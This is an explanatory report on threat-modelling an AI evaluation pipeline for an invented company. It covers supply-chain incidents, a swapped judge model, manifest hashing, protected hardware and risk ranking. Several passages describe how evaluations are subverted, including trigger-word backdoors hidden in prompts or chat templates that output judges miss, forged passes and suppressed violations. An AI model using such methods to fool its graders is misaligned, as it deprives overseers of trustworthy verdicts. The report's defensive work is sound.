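In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware, but LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 of its gateway had a serious SQL injection vulnerability in the code that checks API keys. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. A company that pinned version 1.82.6 in March and then forgot to update it would have kept the vulnerability.

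LiteLLM warns that publishing a fix can increase the danger, because attackers with AI agents can use it to design an attack before users have had time to upgrade. The company plans to send fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to customers of a private registry first. Users of the free version would get those fixes later, although the company says it will still publish all of them.

The invented company can set different waiting times by type of update. A week is reasonable for ordinary releases, because a nightly evaluation rarely needs a new feature right away. A security fix should go in the same day if the pipeline uses the affected part and an attacker can reach it. The flaw in LiteLLM's key check would be urgent for a gateway that accepts connections from the internet, but much less so for a job that accepts no connections and only uses the package to call a judge.

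Before a quick upgrade, the team can run the new version on a separate machine that holds no valuable secrets and regrade some made-up conversations. This would catch obvious changes in the grades, but not malicious code that activates only after a certain date or in the real pipeline.

### Private mirrors and lists of components

A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages and images it uses. If it contains only approved versions, a job can't install a malicious one by mistake, and the team can apply its waiting period in one place. But if the mirror copies each new release automatically, it also copies malicious releases and may continue to supply them after the originals are removed. Trend Micro reports that the malicious Trivy images spread to other companies' mirrors. Whoever administers the mirror can also replace a package, so the inventory should list the mirror, who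 can write to it and who reviews changes.

A list of components, often called a software bill of materials, lets a team find out quickly whether an affected version was in use, even if another package installed it, though it doesn't stop an attack. Companies without one had to search their records after the March attack. LiteLLM published scripts from its users that searched old job logs for the two versions, which only works while the logs exist. The invented company should save a list with the evidence from each night's run, since the packages on the runner today may differ from last Tuesday's. The list should also include the judge, the prompt and any dataset, which an ordinary list of software may leave out.

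### Settings fetched at run time

Pinning a package keeps its code from changing, but that code can still download settings each time it runs. On 27 January 2026, someone at LiteLLM added a malformed entry to the model price file on the project's main branch. Installations that relied on this file silently switched to an older local copy. Some users could not track the cost of newer models for about 20 minutes, until the maintainers reversed the edit. The error affected only cost tracking, but it reached users who had not upgraded LiteLLM. If a package fetched a grading rule in this way, pinning the package would not stop the rule from changing.

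The judge is the most important run-time setting in the invented pipeline. Suppose the chatbot now breaks a rule in 1.5% of its conversations and the judge flags every violation and nothing else. A sample of 2,000 conversations contains 30 violations on average, so the chatbot passes on only about 3% of nights.

The provider starts serving a newer model under the same name. The new model misses 40% of the violations, perhaps because it interprets the prompt more leniently. The pipeline now counts 18 violations on average, or 0.9% of the sample, and the chatbot passes on about 73% of nights. The chatbot has not improved, the repository has no new edits, and the package hashes are unchanged.

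| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Violations found by the judge | 100% | 60% |
| Average count in 2,000 conversations | 30 | 18 |
| Nights on which the chatbot passes | 3% | 73% |

The baseline alarm described earlier would not go off, because it triggers only when the rate rises. An alarm for sudden falls would help, but the team might reasonably take a fall to mean that the chatbot had improved.

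To distinguish the two explanations, the company can have the judge regrade the same 20 known violations every night. If the old judge marked all 20, the chance that the new one would mark at least 19 is about 1 in 1,900. The release system could hold the verdict whenever the judge missed two or more. This adds 1% to the number of gradings. The check is less reliable for small changes, since a judge that missed 10% of violations would fail it only about 61% of the time. The team should also add some harmless conversations to catch a judge that has become too strict.

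The company should also choose a model name that refers to one fixed version, if the provider offers one. It can then compare the old and new judges on the same conversations before it switches, and review the switch like any other configuration change. The provider may eventually withdraw the old version, so the company should make this comparison well before the deadline. The company still has to trust the provider not to change the model behind a fixed name, because it can't compute a hash of a model that runs on the provider's machines.

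## Checking that the approved configuration is the one that ran

A careful review can ensure that the company approves a sound configuration, but not that the pipeline uses it. An intruder can swap the file for a minute, a package can change a default value, and a person who starts a run by hand can override a setting. In the most direct experiment on detecting such changes from the outputs, using a better judge did little to help.

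### What better judges miss

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* introduced DIB-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often evaluators accept an altered AI system. The researchers divided each system into six components: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the retrieval settings and documents, the software dependencies, and the program that edits the model's answers before users see them. A manifest listed a hash of each component.

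The researchers then altered one component at a time and gave each version of the system 120 invented tasks, such as answering a factual question, choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret. They tested one clean version and six altered ones with three pairs of models, running each test three times, for a total of 7,560 graded examples.

| Check | Accepted from the clean system | Accepted from altered systems, on average | Difference |
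|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano, a commercial reasoning model, as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |
| Comparison of manifest hashes | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The altered systems mostly still gave correct answers, and a more capable judge is better at recognising a correct answer. Asking the judge to look for tampering did not help. When prompted to act as a suspicious auditor, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of the clean system's outputs and 52.6% of the outputs from the system with an altered prompt.

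The figures are weaker evidence against strong judges than the paper's title suggests. Three evaluators are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5-nano was also more lenient than the rules towards the clean system. The manifest's perfect score follows from the set-up, because every alteration changed a component it listed and nobody could forge the manifest. But the experiment shows that good answers are weak evidence of which system produced them. In one pair of models, the substitute scored 100%, against 92.8% for the model it replaced.

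### A limit on every test of outputs

The same paper proves a bound that applies to any judge, however capable. It uses ε for the average difference between the clean and altered systems' outputs on the test inputs. For a single input, the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities the two systems assign to the same set of possible outputs. If ε is 0.001, the alteration affects roughly one output in a thousand.

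Suppose a test examines N outputs, drawn independently, and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of an alarm for the altered system and its chance of one for the clean system:

|P(alarm, altered) − P(alarm, clean)| ≤ N × ε

Each output adds at most ε to the advantage, so N outputs add at most Nε. With ε = 0.001 and N = 100, the advantage is at most 0.1. A test that wrongly flags the clean system 5% of the time can therefore flag the altered one at most 15% of the time. If ε is zero, the advantage is zero for any number of outputs.

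The bound still allows small changes to be detected in larger samples. With 2,000 outputs, Nε is 2, which places no limit on detection because an advantage can't exceed 1. If one output in a thousand contains something that the clean system would never produce, about 3,000 outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it. If the change only affects how often ordinary answers appear, a test may need far more. The paper's general guarantee requires (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) outputs for an error rate of δ, or about 7.4 million for an error rate of 5%.

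An alteration can also have no visible effect on the test inputs but a large effect on others. The hidden instruction mentioned earlier, which every judge accepted, took effect only when the user's message contained a certain word. When it did, the altered systems gave harmful outputs in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If one message in 10,000 contained the word, a tester who didn't know it would need about 10,000 messages on average to encounter it. The manifest comparison detected the instruction without any test messages, because the prompt's hash had changed.

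DIB-Bench alters the system under test, not the grader, so applying its results to an evaluation pipeline's own settings is an inference. Raising the invented pipeline's threshold from 1% to 3% doesn't change any of the chatbot's replies. For someone who reads only the conversations, ε is therefore zero, and they can't detect the edit however many they read. The same is true of overwriting a baseline in the state file. Moving the position marker changes which conversations the run selects, but each one is genuine, so a reader would need a separate record of the day's traffic to notice that some were missing.

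### What a manifest misses

A manifest reveals changes only in the components it lists. The researchers tested this by changing two components that their manifest omitted. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, altered a third of the outputs, and adding an instruction to the chat template altered 77.5% of them. The manifest comparison passed both times. When the researchers put the trigger-word instruction in the chat template, neither the output tests nor the manifest comparison detected it, and 86.2% of the outputs on messages containing the trigger word were harmful. Including a hash of the template in the manifest would have exposed the change. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluation reports list the components whose hashes were compared.

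The comparison also flags harmless changes, because a hash can't distinguish them from attacks. When the researchers reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, or recorded a minor update to a dependency, the system made the same decisions as before but failed the comparison.

An edit that goes through approval gets a new approved hash before it runs, so it doesn't cause an alarm. An alarm means that somebody bypassed the approval, which is worth investigating even if the edit was harmless. Separate hashes for each component make the investigation easier. In DIB-Bench, the mismatch always identified the component that the researchers had altered.

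### The check, step by step

For the invented pipeline, the check has six steps:

1. The team declares every component that can affect the verdict. Besides the five settings, the list includes the grading program, the workflow file, the packages, the container image, and any default or override that applies to the run.
2. A program works out the final value of each setting, writes the values in a fixed order and computes a hash of each component. Without the fixed order, identical settings could produce different hashes.
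3. Someone outside the team approves the resulting manifest and stores it where the pipeline's engineers can't change it.
4. When the nightly job starts, the pipeline records a hash of each component that it has actually loaded.
5. A separate service compares this record with the approved manifest. If anything differs or is missing, the release system holds the verdict.
6. The service signs the result, together with the manifest's hash, the chatbot's version, the sample size, the verdict and the time.

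Strict access rules meant to let only approved settings reach the runner do not replace the fourth and fifth steps. SLSA advises against relying on such rules, because they are hard to get right and tend to loosen over time. It recommends requiring signed evidence for each item. The hashes must come from what the program loaded, because an intruder could restore the original file before a later check of the repository.

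The approver needs to be independent as well as have a separate login. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs an evaluation also maintains the reference manifest, and prefers that an outside body, such as a regulator, maintain it. The invented company could give its external auditor a copy of each approved manifest so that nobody could later replace the manifest unnoticed.

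A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message. An attacker who can use the secret key can sign any message, so that key must not be on the runner, where every installed package could reach it.

A team can use an existing format for the signed result. in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software, maintains formats for common cases. Its test-result format has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed.

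Moving the key still leaves a weakness in the fourth step. If hostile code controls the runner, it can load one configuration and report the hash of another, and the signing service will sign a false record. The service can reduce this risk by fetching the approved configuration itself and passing it to the job, instead of relying on the runner's report. Hostile code could still ignore that configuration and use another. To rule that out, somebody has to repeat the calculation elsewhere or run it on hardware the attacker can't alter.

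### Checking a state file that changes every night

A hash of the approved state file would be out of date after one run, but the company can check that each run starts with exactly the state that the previous run left behind.

For every run, the signing service writes a record containing the hashes of the previous record, the state the run read, and the state it wrote. Suppose somebody moves the position marker on Tuesday afternoon. The state that Tuesday's run reads no longer matches the state that Monday's run wrote, so the release system holds back the verdict. The run will still overwrite the marker with a normal value, but the mismatch stays in the records. Deleting Tuesday's record doesn't help the attacker, because Wednesday's record contains its hash.

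An attacker who controlled both the records and the signing key could rebuild the whole chain. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every night exposes this, since a rebuilt chain would not match the auditor's copy. The grant-evaluation design uses a more elaborate version, an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers every entry, which allows a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Short proofs are useful for a log with thousands of entries a day, but a simple chain is enough for a pipeline with one run a night.

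Chained records reveal edits between runs, but not bad values that the job itself wrote. SLSA's strictest build level addresses a similar problem by requiring platforms to prevent one run from planting false entries in a build cache that another run uses. Either only the platform may write to the cache, or every entry needs trustworthy provenance. A state file can't be isolated in the same way, because its purpose is to influence the next run. The team should therefore treat it as a declared input and record which run produced it.

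To catch bad values from the job, a second machine can recalculate the marker and the baseline each morning and recount the judge's saved marks. The results should match the job's exactly, and the check takes almost no compute. Regrading the conversations takes more compute and is less exact, since a language model may mark the same conversation differently the second time. If the judge gives a different mark on 1% of conversations, regrading a night's sample of 2,000 that nobody has tampered with produces about 20 differences. If hostile code had turned 35 violations into passes, regrading would produce about 54 differences, far more than chance would explain.

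The second machine has to be independent of the first. SLSA makes this point about rebuilding software to check a build, because rebuilders that all run the same vulnerable program can be compromised by the same attack. If both of the company's machines installed the same malicious package, they would produce the same false count. Since counting marks takes only a few lines of code, the company can write a separate program that uses no outside packages.

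### Provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance is signed metadata that records what an artifact was made from and by which process. SLSA defines levels for how far a user can trust this metadata. Version 1.2 has two tracks. The Build track covers how a platform turns source code into software and has three levels above zero. The Source track covers how people change the code and has four levels. An early draft of SLSA touched on both subjects, but version 1.0 kept only builds. Version 1.2 restored source code changes in more detail, as SLSA (2025) explained when it published a release candidate for comment in November 2025.

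SLSA was designed for software packages, so the last column of this table is an inference based on treating the verdict as the product of a build.

| Level | Requirement | Equivalent for an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the software was built | The report identifies the configuration it used |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Anyone who edits the saved report breaks its signature |
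| Build 3 | Runs can't influence one another, and build steps can't reach the signing key | Code in the grading job can't sign a verdict or tamper with later runs |
| Source 1 | Version control | Each version of the settings is identifiable |
| Source 2 | A permanent history with signed records of each change | A reversed edit stays visible |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's rules | A gap in the review rules shows up in the records |
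| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Nobody can change the threshold alone |

According to SLSA, the first build level prevents mistakes, but its provenance is easy to forge. The second deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, though it may still be easy to attack. To defeat the third, an attacker has to exploit a weakness that most adversaries are not capable of exploiting.

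The TanStack attack shows why the difference between the second and third levels matters. The malicious packages carried valid provenance that correctly named the project's repository and release workflow. The security company StepSecurity described this provenance as level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) instead classifies the package registry's built-in provenance as level 2, because the build platform let one run poison another's cache and let build steps reach the credential used for signing. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its specification does forbid both at level 3.

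A check for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the packages, because those names were accurate. SLSA points out that checking whether each run succeeded would have exposed them, since both runs failed. The invented release system should likewise reject a passing result from a job that ended in an error, even if the signature is valid.

At level 3, users still have to trust someone. To reach it on GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so whoever controls that workflow could compromise the builds. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, which would let users check the machine that runs a build, is still a draft.

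SLSA's levels also don't cover code quality, a producer who deliberately ships malicious software, or a reviewer who approves a bad change without reading it. They describe one artifact, not the packages it depends on, and the threat model treats anything a program loads while running as a separate matter. In the invented pipeline, this last exclusion probably applies to the hosted judge.

SLSA leaves a further gap for evaluations because it lets the build process report the hash of its own output without the platform checking it. This is acceptable for software, because a user checks the source and build process, and an attacker gains nothing by falsely claiming to have produced some other file. In an evaluation, however, the output is the verdict. If hostile code in the job writes "pass", the provenance can correctly list the approved configuration, judge and chatbot even though the verdict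 is false. A company that adopts SLSA for its evaluations therefore also needs to recompute the verdict or protect the calculation.

### Protected hardware and the grant-evaluation design

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the April 2026 design for scoring grant applications, protects the calculation with a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the operating system and the cloud company can't read or change what happens inside. The design works as follows:

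1. The agency records a hash of the application as it arrived. A program then strips out invisible content, notes anything suspicious and records a hash of the cleaned text.
2. The processor measures what it has loaded, including the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt and the settings. It signs this measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, along with a fresh number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
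3. An independent verifier compares the measurement with the approved manifest, which the agency published when it adopted the policy.
4. The model scores the application inside the protected environment.
5. The environment signs a bundle with the hashes, the measurement, the time and the scores before they leave.

The design addresses six threats, three of which appeared earlier as scenarios for the invented pipeline.

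| Threat | Main defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants tailor proposals to the model | The agency keeps the model and rubric secret | Applicants may infer preferences from past decisions |
| A proposal contains hidden instructions to the model | The cleaning program | New ways of hiding text |
| Someone changes the scores afterwards | The signature on the bundle | Flaws in the hardware or its keys |
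| The agency runs the wrong model or rubric | Comparison with the manifest | A manifest that approves the wrong version |
| Someone removes text from a proposal before scoring | The hash of the original file | Tampering with the log outside the hardware |
| The cloud operator reads the model or rubric | Encrypted memory | Clues from timing or power use |

The paper argues for these defences but doesn't test a prototype. It treats a valid signature as evidence that the approved model and rubric processed a particular input and that nobody changed the result, but not that the model scores well, the rubric is fair or the training data were unbiased. If the invented company approved a judge that misses 60% of violations, the protected hardware would still produce valid signatures for its nightly results.

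The grant design's defence against missing text relies partly on an ordinary log, because the design records the original application before it enters the protected environment. This limits the defence's use for the invented pipeline, whose sampling program chooses conversations before the judge reads them. If that program ran outside the hardware with a false position marker, the hardware would correctly certify that the judge had graded the sample it received, even though it was the wrong sample. The company would have to move the sampling inside the hardware or recompute it.

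*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that runs AI safety benchmarks in a protected environment. The environment loads the model, the test program and the dataset, and signs a statement that ties a hash of each to the result. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

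Producing 100,000 tokens (units of text) cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the cost of the unprotected cores relative to the graphics processor. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. If the invented judge wrote 50 tokens about each of 2,000 conversations, the prototype would need about 15 hours and the graphics processor about eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

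Anyone who relies on such a system has to trust the hardware's maker, which for this prototype was AWS. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let each reader choose whom to trust. But it would also give attackers more chances to steal the model or the test questions, because a break in any one of the systems would expose them.

Protected hardware could also help with the hosted judge, whose hash the company can't compute. The grant-evaluation paper describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model, software and prompt it has approved. If the judge ran on such a service, the company could verify which model had graded its conversations.

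### Planting known violations

Checking the configuration doesn't show whether the pipeline still catches violations. The company can test that by planting conversations it knows break the rules. The 20 known violations described earlier, which the judge regrades every night, are a simple version of this test. Planting conversations in the log also tests the sampling, the suppression list and the count.

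No published experiment appears to have tested planted violations in a pipeline of this kind. The closest evidence is again from DIB-Bench, where each alteration was easiest to detect on the tasks that tested the altered behaviour. When the researchers altered the program that edits answers, the rules accepted none of the answers to the secret-keeping tasks or to a set of planted test questions. But most alterations still scored close to 100% on most kinds of task. Planted violations probably have the same weakness, so a set without refund promises wouldn't reveal a suppression entry that hides such promises.

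Twenty planted violations would use up the whole limit of 20, so the pipeline has to remove them before it compares the count with the threshold. An attacker could then hide real violations by labelling them as planted. A different team should therefore own the list of planted conversations, and the release system should remove those conversations itself. The planted conversations also have to look like real ones, because hostile code that recognised them could grade them correctly and let real violations through.

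Planting individual violations doesn't test where the threshold is set, so that needs a separate check. After loading the configuration, the job can apply the gate to two stored sets of marks, each covering 2,000 conversations. The set with 20 violations should pass and the set with 21 should fail. If somebody had raised the threshold to 3%, both would pass. The check requires no new judging because the marks already exist.

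### How the three checks compare

The table applies each check to four of the edits described earlier. The marker edit is the one that leaves 5% of the day's conversations. The results are inferences from how the checks work, since no experiment has tested the checks on these edits.

| Edit | Reading the outputs | Planting known violations | Comparing manifests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 1% to 3% | Misses it | Detects it only with sets of marks on either side of the limit | Detects it |
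| Suppression entry hides 35 of 50 violations | 59% chance of meeting a hidden violation among 50 conversations | Detects it if the planted set includes refund promises | Detects it |
| Sample cut from 2,000 to 100 | Misses it | Detects it if the company plants conversations before sampling | Detects it |
| Position marker moved forward | Misses it | Detects it if the planted conversations are spread over the day | Misses it without chained records or recomputation |

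A reader who finds a violation hidden by the suppression entry will detect the edit only if they also notice that the count left it out and don't accept the explanation that it is a known false alarm. In a planted set of 20 violations with the same mix as the bad chatbot's, the entry would hide 14, which is much harder to dismiss.

The check catches the smaller sample and the moved marker only if the company adds the planted conversations before sampling. In that case, if 20 of them normally reach the judge, only about one would arrive after either edit. If the company added them after sampling, all 20 would still arrive and the check would pass.

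Comparing manifests is the strongest check on the three configuration edits. It takes little work, doesn't depend on chance and identifies the setting that changed. It fails when the company has nothing to hash, such as when a provider puts a weaker judge behind the same name. Planted violations can reveal that change. Both checks can miss hostile code that changes the count after the job has loaded the approved settings, if the code doesn't alter the planted conversations. Recounting the saved marks on the second machine would catch this unless the code had also changed the marks. The company would then have to regrade the conversations.

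## Ranking the threats and judging the finished threat model

The invented company now has more threats than it can deal with at once. Security teams usually rank threats by scoring how likely and how harmful each one is. They can also count how many people an attacker must win over to get a false pass through.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

To score threats, a team usually rates each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiplies the two ratings and starts with the highest product. The grid of possible results is called a risk matrix. It is quick to fill in and takes harm into account. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the method with a public health example, note that it can get people to discuss risks and help them separate high risks from low ones.

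Multiplying the ratings is the weak point, because ratings like these are ordinal. They put categories in order without fixing the distances between them, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, criticised a draft security standard for industrial control systems that multiplied such ratings. If the categories had letters instead of numbers, B times C would have no meaning. Braband also shows that two scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

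A risk matrix can even reverse the order of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives the example of two fuel leaks rated with a US military matrix. The matrix rates a leak of one ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, as "medium", and a leak of ten pounds once a week as "high".

The same thing could happen in the invented pipeline. Suppose a likelihood score of 5 means more than ten times a year and a 2 means once in 10 to 100 years. Suppose also that an impact score of 1 means a loss below $1,000 and a 3 means $10,000 to $100,000. Accidental damage to the state file that happens 20 times a year and costs $500 each time scores 5 × 1 = 5. A false pass through a stolen login that happens once in 20 years and costs $50,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6. The stolen login ranks higher, although it costs an average of $2,500 a year and the accidents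 cost $10,000.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Evaluation pipelines probably fit that pattern, since honest mistakes are common and mostly minor, while a deliberate false pass is rare and severe.

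The critics disagree about the remedy. Krisper would replace matrices with real quantities and probability distributions. Braband thinks matrices are too widely used to give up, so he would keep them but stop multiplying the scores. In his approach, the team places each threat in a cell, works out what would move it to an acceptable one, and then reassesses all the threats, because a new control can affect several of them.

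Krisper's remedy is better mathematics, but it needs frequencies, and there is no public record for estimating how often people falsify AI evaluations. The invented company could use Braband's grid to compare harm, but for likelihood it would do better to start from something it can look up.

### Counting the people an attacker needs

Access rights are on record, so a team can count how many people would have to take part in an attack without guessing how often attacks happen. Blockchain researchers use a similar measure, the Nakamoto coefficient. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025) describes it as the smallest number of parties that must coordinate to exceed a chosen threshold of control over a network. In software supply chains, *SoK* (2024) treats requiring several independent people or keys as a category of defence. Its examples include two-person code review and signatures that need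 a quorum of key holders.

To apply the idea to an evaluation, the team lists the controls that an attack has to get past, and for each control the combinations of people who could defeat it. The count is the size of the smallest group that can defeat them all:

count = min |P|, over all groups P that can defeat every control on the path

Suppose a new threshold has to pass a review and then a comparison with the approved manifest. Two engineers can defeat the review together, or the repository administrator can switch it off alone. Only the person who approves manifests can defeat the comparison. The smallest group that can defeat both checks is the administrator and the approver, so the count is 2.

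If the administrator also has write access to the approved manifest, the number of people an attacker must win over drops to 1, although the company still has two controls. If an attacker has a 5% chance per year of winning over any one person, the chance of winning over two independent people is 0.25%. With one administrator over both controls, it is at least 5%, or 20 times as high.

The count also depends on whether the unit is a person, an account or a key. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) points out that an organisation running a thousand blockchain validators is one party to a conspiracy, but an attacker who has to break each key faces a thousand separate problems. In a company, one engineer may control both a personal account and a robot account that can approve changes. SLSA's *Source*, the current requirements for protecting source code, therefore asks for two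 trusted persons, not two accounts. It lets organisations exempt trusted robots from review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. If an exempt robot fails this condition, the count falls back to 1.

A thief may also get several people's passwords from one poorly protected computer. The team should count people when considering insiders and separate break-ins when considering outsiders, then plan with the lower number.

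Even a correct count leaves out how much harm the attack would do and how hard each person is to win over. A careless contractor counts the same as a careful head of security, and two people who report to the same executive count as two even though they may not be independent. A count is therefore most useful for finding attacks that one person could carry out alone.

### The attack paths in the invented pipeline

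Suppose the company has six engineers, one repository administrator, and two administrators each for storage, the CI/CD platform and the conversation database. At first, anyone who can push a branch can run the job with its secrets before anyone reviews the code.

The new controls include the independent second machine described earlier, which a member of the security team administers. This machine now repeats the whole run whenever a verdict decides a release, selecting the conversations by date. The release system requires a pass from both machines.

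| Attack path | Who could do it alone at first | Count before | Main new control | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the configuration | 7: the engineers and the repository administrator | 1 | Approval from outside the team, and manifest comparison | 2 |
| Change the grading code | 1: the repository administrator | 1 | Review rules that the administrator can't switch off, manifest comparison, second machine | 4 |
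| Alter the state file | 11: those 7, plus the storage and platform administrators | 1 | Second machine | 2 |
| Post a forged pass | 9: those 7, plus the platform administrators | 1 | Second machine | 2 |
| Change marks through a package | Whoever controls any one installed package | 1 | Pinning, second machine | 2 |
| Delete bad conversations from the log | 2: the database administrators | 1 | None yet | 1 |
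| Serve a weaker judge under the same name | Staff at the provider | 1 | Nightly grading of known violations | 1 |

Every path starts with a count of 1, so the number of people who could act alone has to break the tie. Letting only the reviewed branch use the job's secrets would remove the six engineers from both the state path and the forged-pass path, leaving five people on one and three on the other. That change is probably a day's work, so it should come first. If the job installs 40 packages with different maintainers, at least 40 outsiders could act alone, and pinning them is also quick. The configuration comes next, with seven people, all of whom know the pipeline well.

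After these changes, more controls on the grading code would add very little, because an attacker would choose an easier path. The log needs attention next because both machines read it, so a database administrator who deletes conversations distorts the results from both. The company could copy each conversation to protected storage as soon as the chatbot sends its reply.

The known violations make a weaker judge easier to notice, but the count stays at 1 because a provider that recognised those conversations could grade them correctly. The second machine doesn't help, since it calls the same provider.

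The table also depends on who runs the second machine. A platform administrator would be a natural choice, but could then alter the state or forge a pass on one machine and approve the result on the other. Both counts would fall from 2 to 1, even though the list of controls stayed the same. The team should therefore recalculate the counts whenever someone takes over another person's duties.

### The threat model on half a page

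A release manager or auditor should be able to read the main document in a few minutes. The inventory, the diagram and the attack paths can go in appendices. The invented company's version might read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | The verdict and its evidence come first, then credentials, then customers' conversations. |
| Attackers | Anyone with write access, whatever their skill, and outsiders up to RAND's level 3. We treat the chatbot's replies and customers' messages as untrusted text. |
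| Scope | Code, configuration, state, conversation log, choice of judge, secrets, saved evidence, scheduler and delivery channel, and the rules on who may change each of them. |
| Exclusions | Attacks inside the judge provider's systems, physical access to the platform's runners, theft of prepared tests (we use none), and methods that only levels 4 and 5 can use. |
| Controls | Outside approval of settings, manifest comparison, secrets limited to the reviewed branch, pinned packages, chained state records, known violations every night, and a second machine for release decisions. The first complete run on each candidate counts. |
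| Accepted risks | The provider could serve a weaker judge that recognises our known violations. Until 1 March 2027, a database administrator could delete conversations before either machine reads them. |
| Owner | The head of security, who accepted these risks on 1 December 2026. The next full review is due by 1 June 2027. |

Outside readers need the row on accepted risks most, because it describes the false passes that could still get through. The company is less likely to forget the log risk if it has an end date.

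### Turning MITRE ATLAS into rules

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and mitigations for them. A team can use it to look for threats missing from its model, but it doesn't measure how exposed the team's own system is. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns the catalogue into rules that a program can apply to evidence about a system.

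An assessor first scores up to 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), using only evidence such as files, logs and scan reports. The framework links each ATLAS mitigation to mandatory controls, which nothing can replace, and compensating controls, which can stand in for one another. A mitigation is as strong as its weakest mandatory control or its strongest compensating control, whichever is lower:

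strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

Suppose a mitigation against threshold tampering has two mandatory controls, a review scored 3 and a manifest comparison scored 1. Its compensating controls are known violations, scored 2, and regrading, scored 0. The mitigation's strength is min(1, 2) = 1, so the good review doesn't make up for the poor comparison.

The program then gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. The level is 3 if any core mitigation is absent. It is 0 only if every core mitigation is at full strength and every optional one is at 2 or more. The system's owner supplies or confirms a separate impact rating, also from 0 to 3.

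Huang and colleagues checked the rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples across all permitted scores. They looked for results outside the scale, cases without a result, violations of the order of the rules, and cases where a stronger control made an attack more feasible. None of the 302 searches found any of these problems. This proves that the rules are consistent, but not that they predict which attacks would succeed.

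They also applied the framework to five open-source AI projects. Only 15 of the controls left evidence in a public repository, and those were enough to assess 54 techniques. The researchers then recalculated the results as if eight of those controls were at full strength wherever they applied. The number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine in KServe, a system for running AI models, and from zero to nine in each of the other four projects. But every project still had techniques at the highest level, because some core controls were still missing.

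In a more realistic test, the researchers added a component list and an automatic code scan to copies of two projects. In each, one technique fell from level 1 to level 0.

The framework's summary index, which multiplies feasibility by impact and adds up the results, fell from 198 to 184 for KServe. The whole fall came from seven techniques that moved from level 1 to level 0, while the 19 at the highest level stayed there. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic and rely mainly on the number of techniques at each level, which avoids the problem with ordinal scores.

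The scoring still involves judgement. Two assessors who scored the same 30 items agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 96.7%. They tended to disagree when a document described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. Linking mitigations to controls also involves choices. When the researchers made every linked control mandatory, all 54 techniques in all five projects were at the highest level both before and after the improvements.

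Huang and colleagues deliberately don't estimate how often attacks happen. They assume that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying, and calculate whether a given technique remains feasible despite the controls. This approach suits AI evaluations, where any frequency would be invented. An assessor can check a repository for a review rule, but not for how many people want to get round it. Without frequencies, however, a company can't tell from the result whether a control is worth its cost.

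For the invented pipeline, the framework would be useful for tracking controls from one release to the next. It would not replace the count, because the rules combine the strengths of controls but do not account for who administers them. Two strong controls would get full marks even if one person could switch off both.

### How threat models go wrong

A threat model can look complete and still fail to protect the verdict. An outside reader can check for a sign of each of these four problems in an hour or two.

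| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scope stops at the repository, but the state file is in cloud storage | Every item in the inventory has a commit history, yet the job holds a credential for a location that isn't listed | Start from the job's credentials and trace what each can read and write |
| One person can change a setting and its approved hash | The same name is on both access lists, or one account both proposed and approved a manifest | Give the two rights to people with different managers |
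| Staff ignore alarms because most changes are harmless | People close alarms within seconds, with the same comment each time | Hold the release until a second person has recorded the cause |
| Nobody updates the document | It names a former employee or a judge that the provider has withdrawn | Make one person responsible and set events that require a review |

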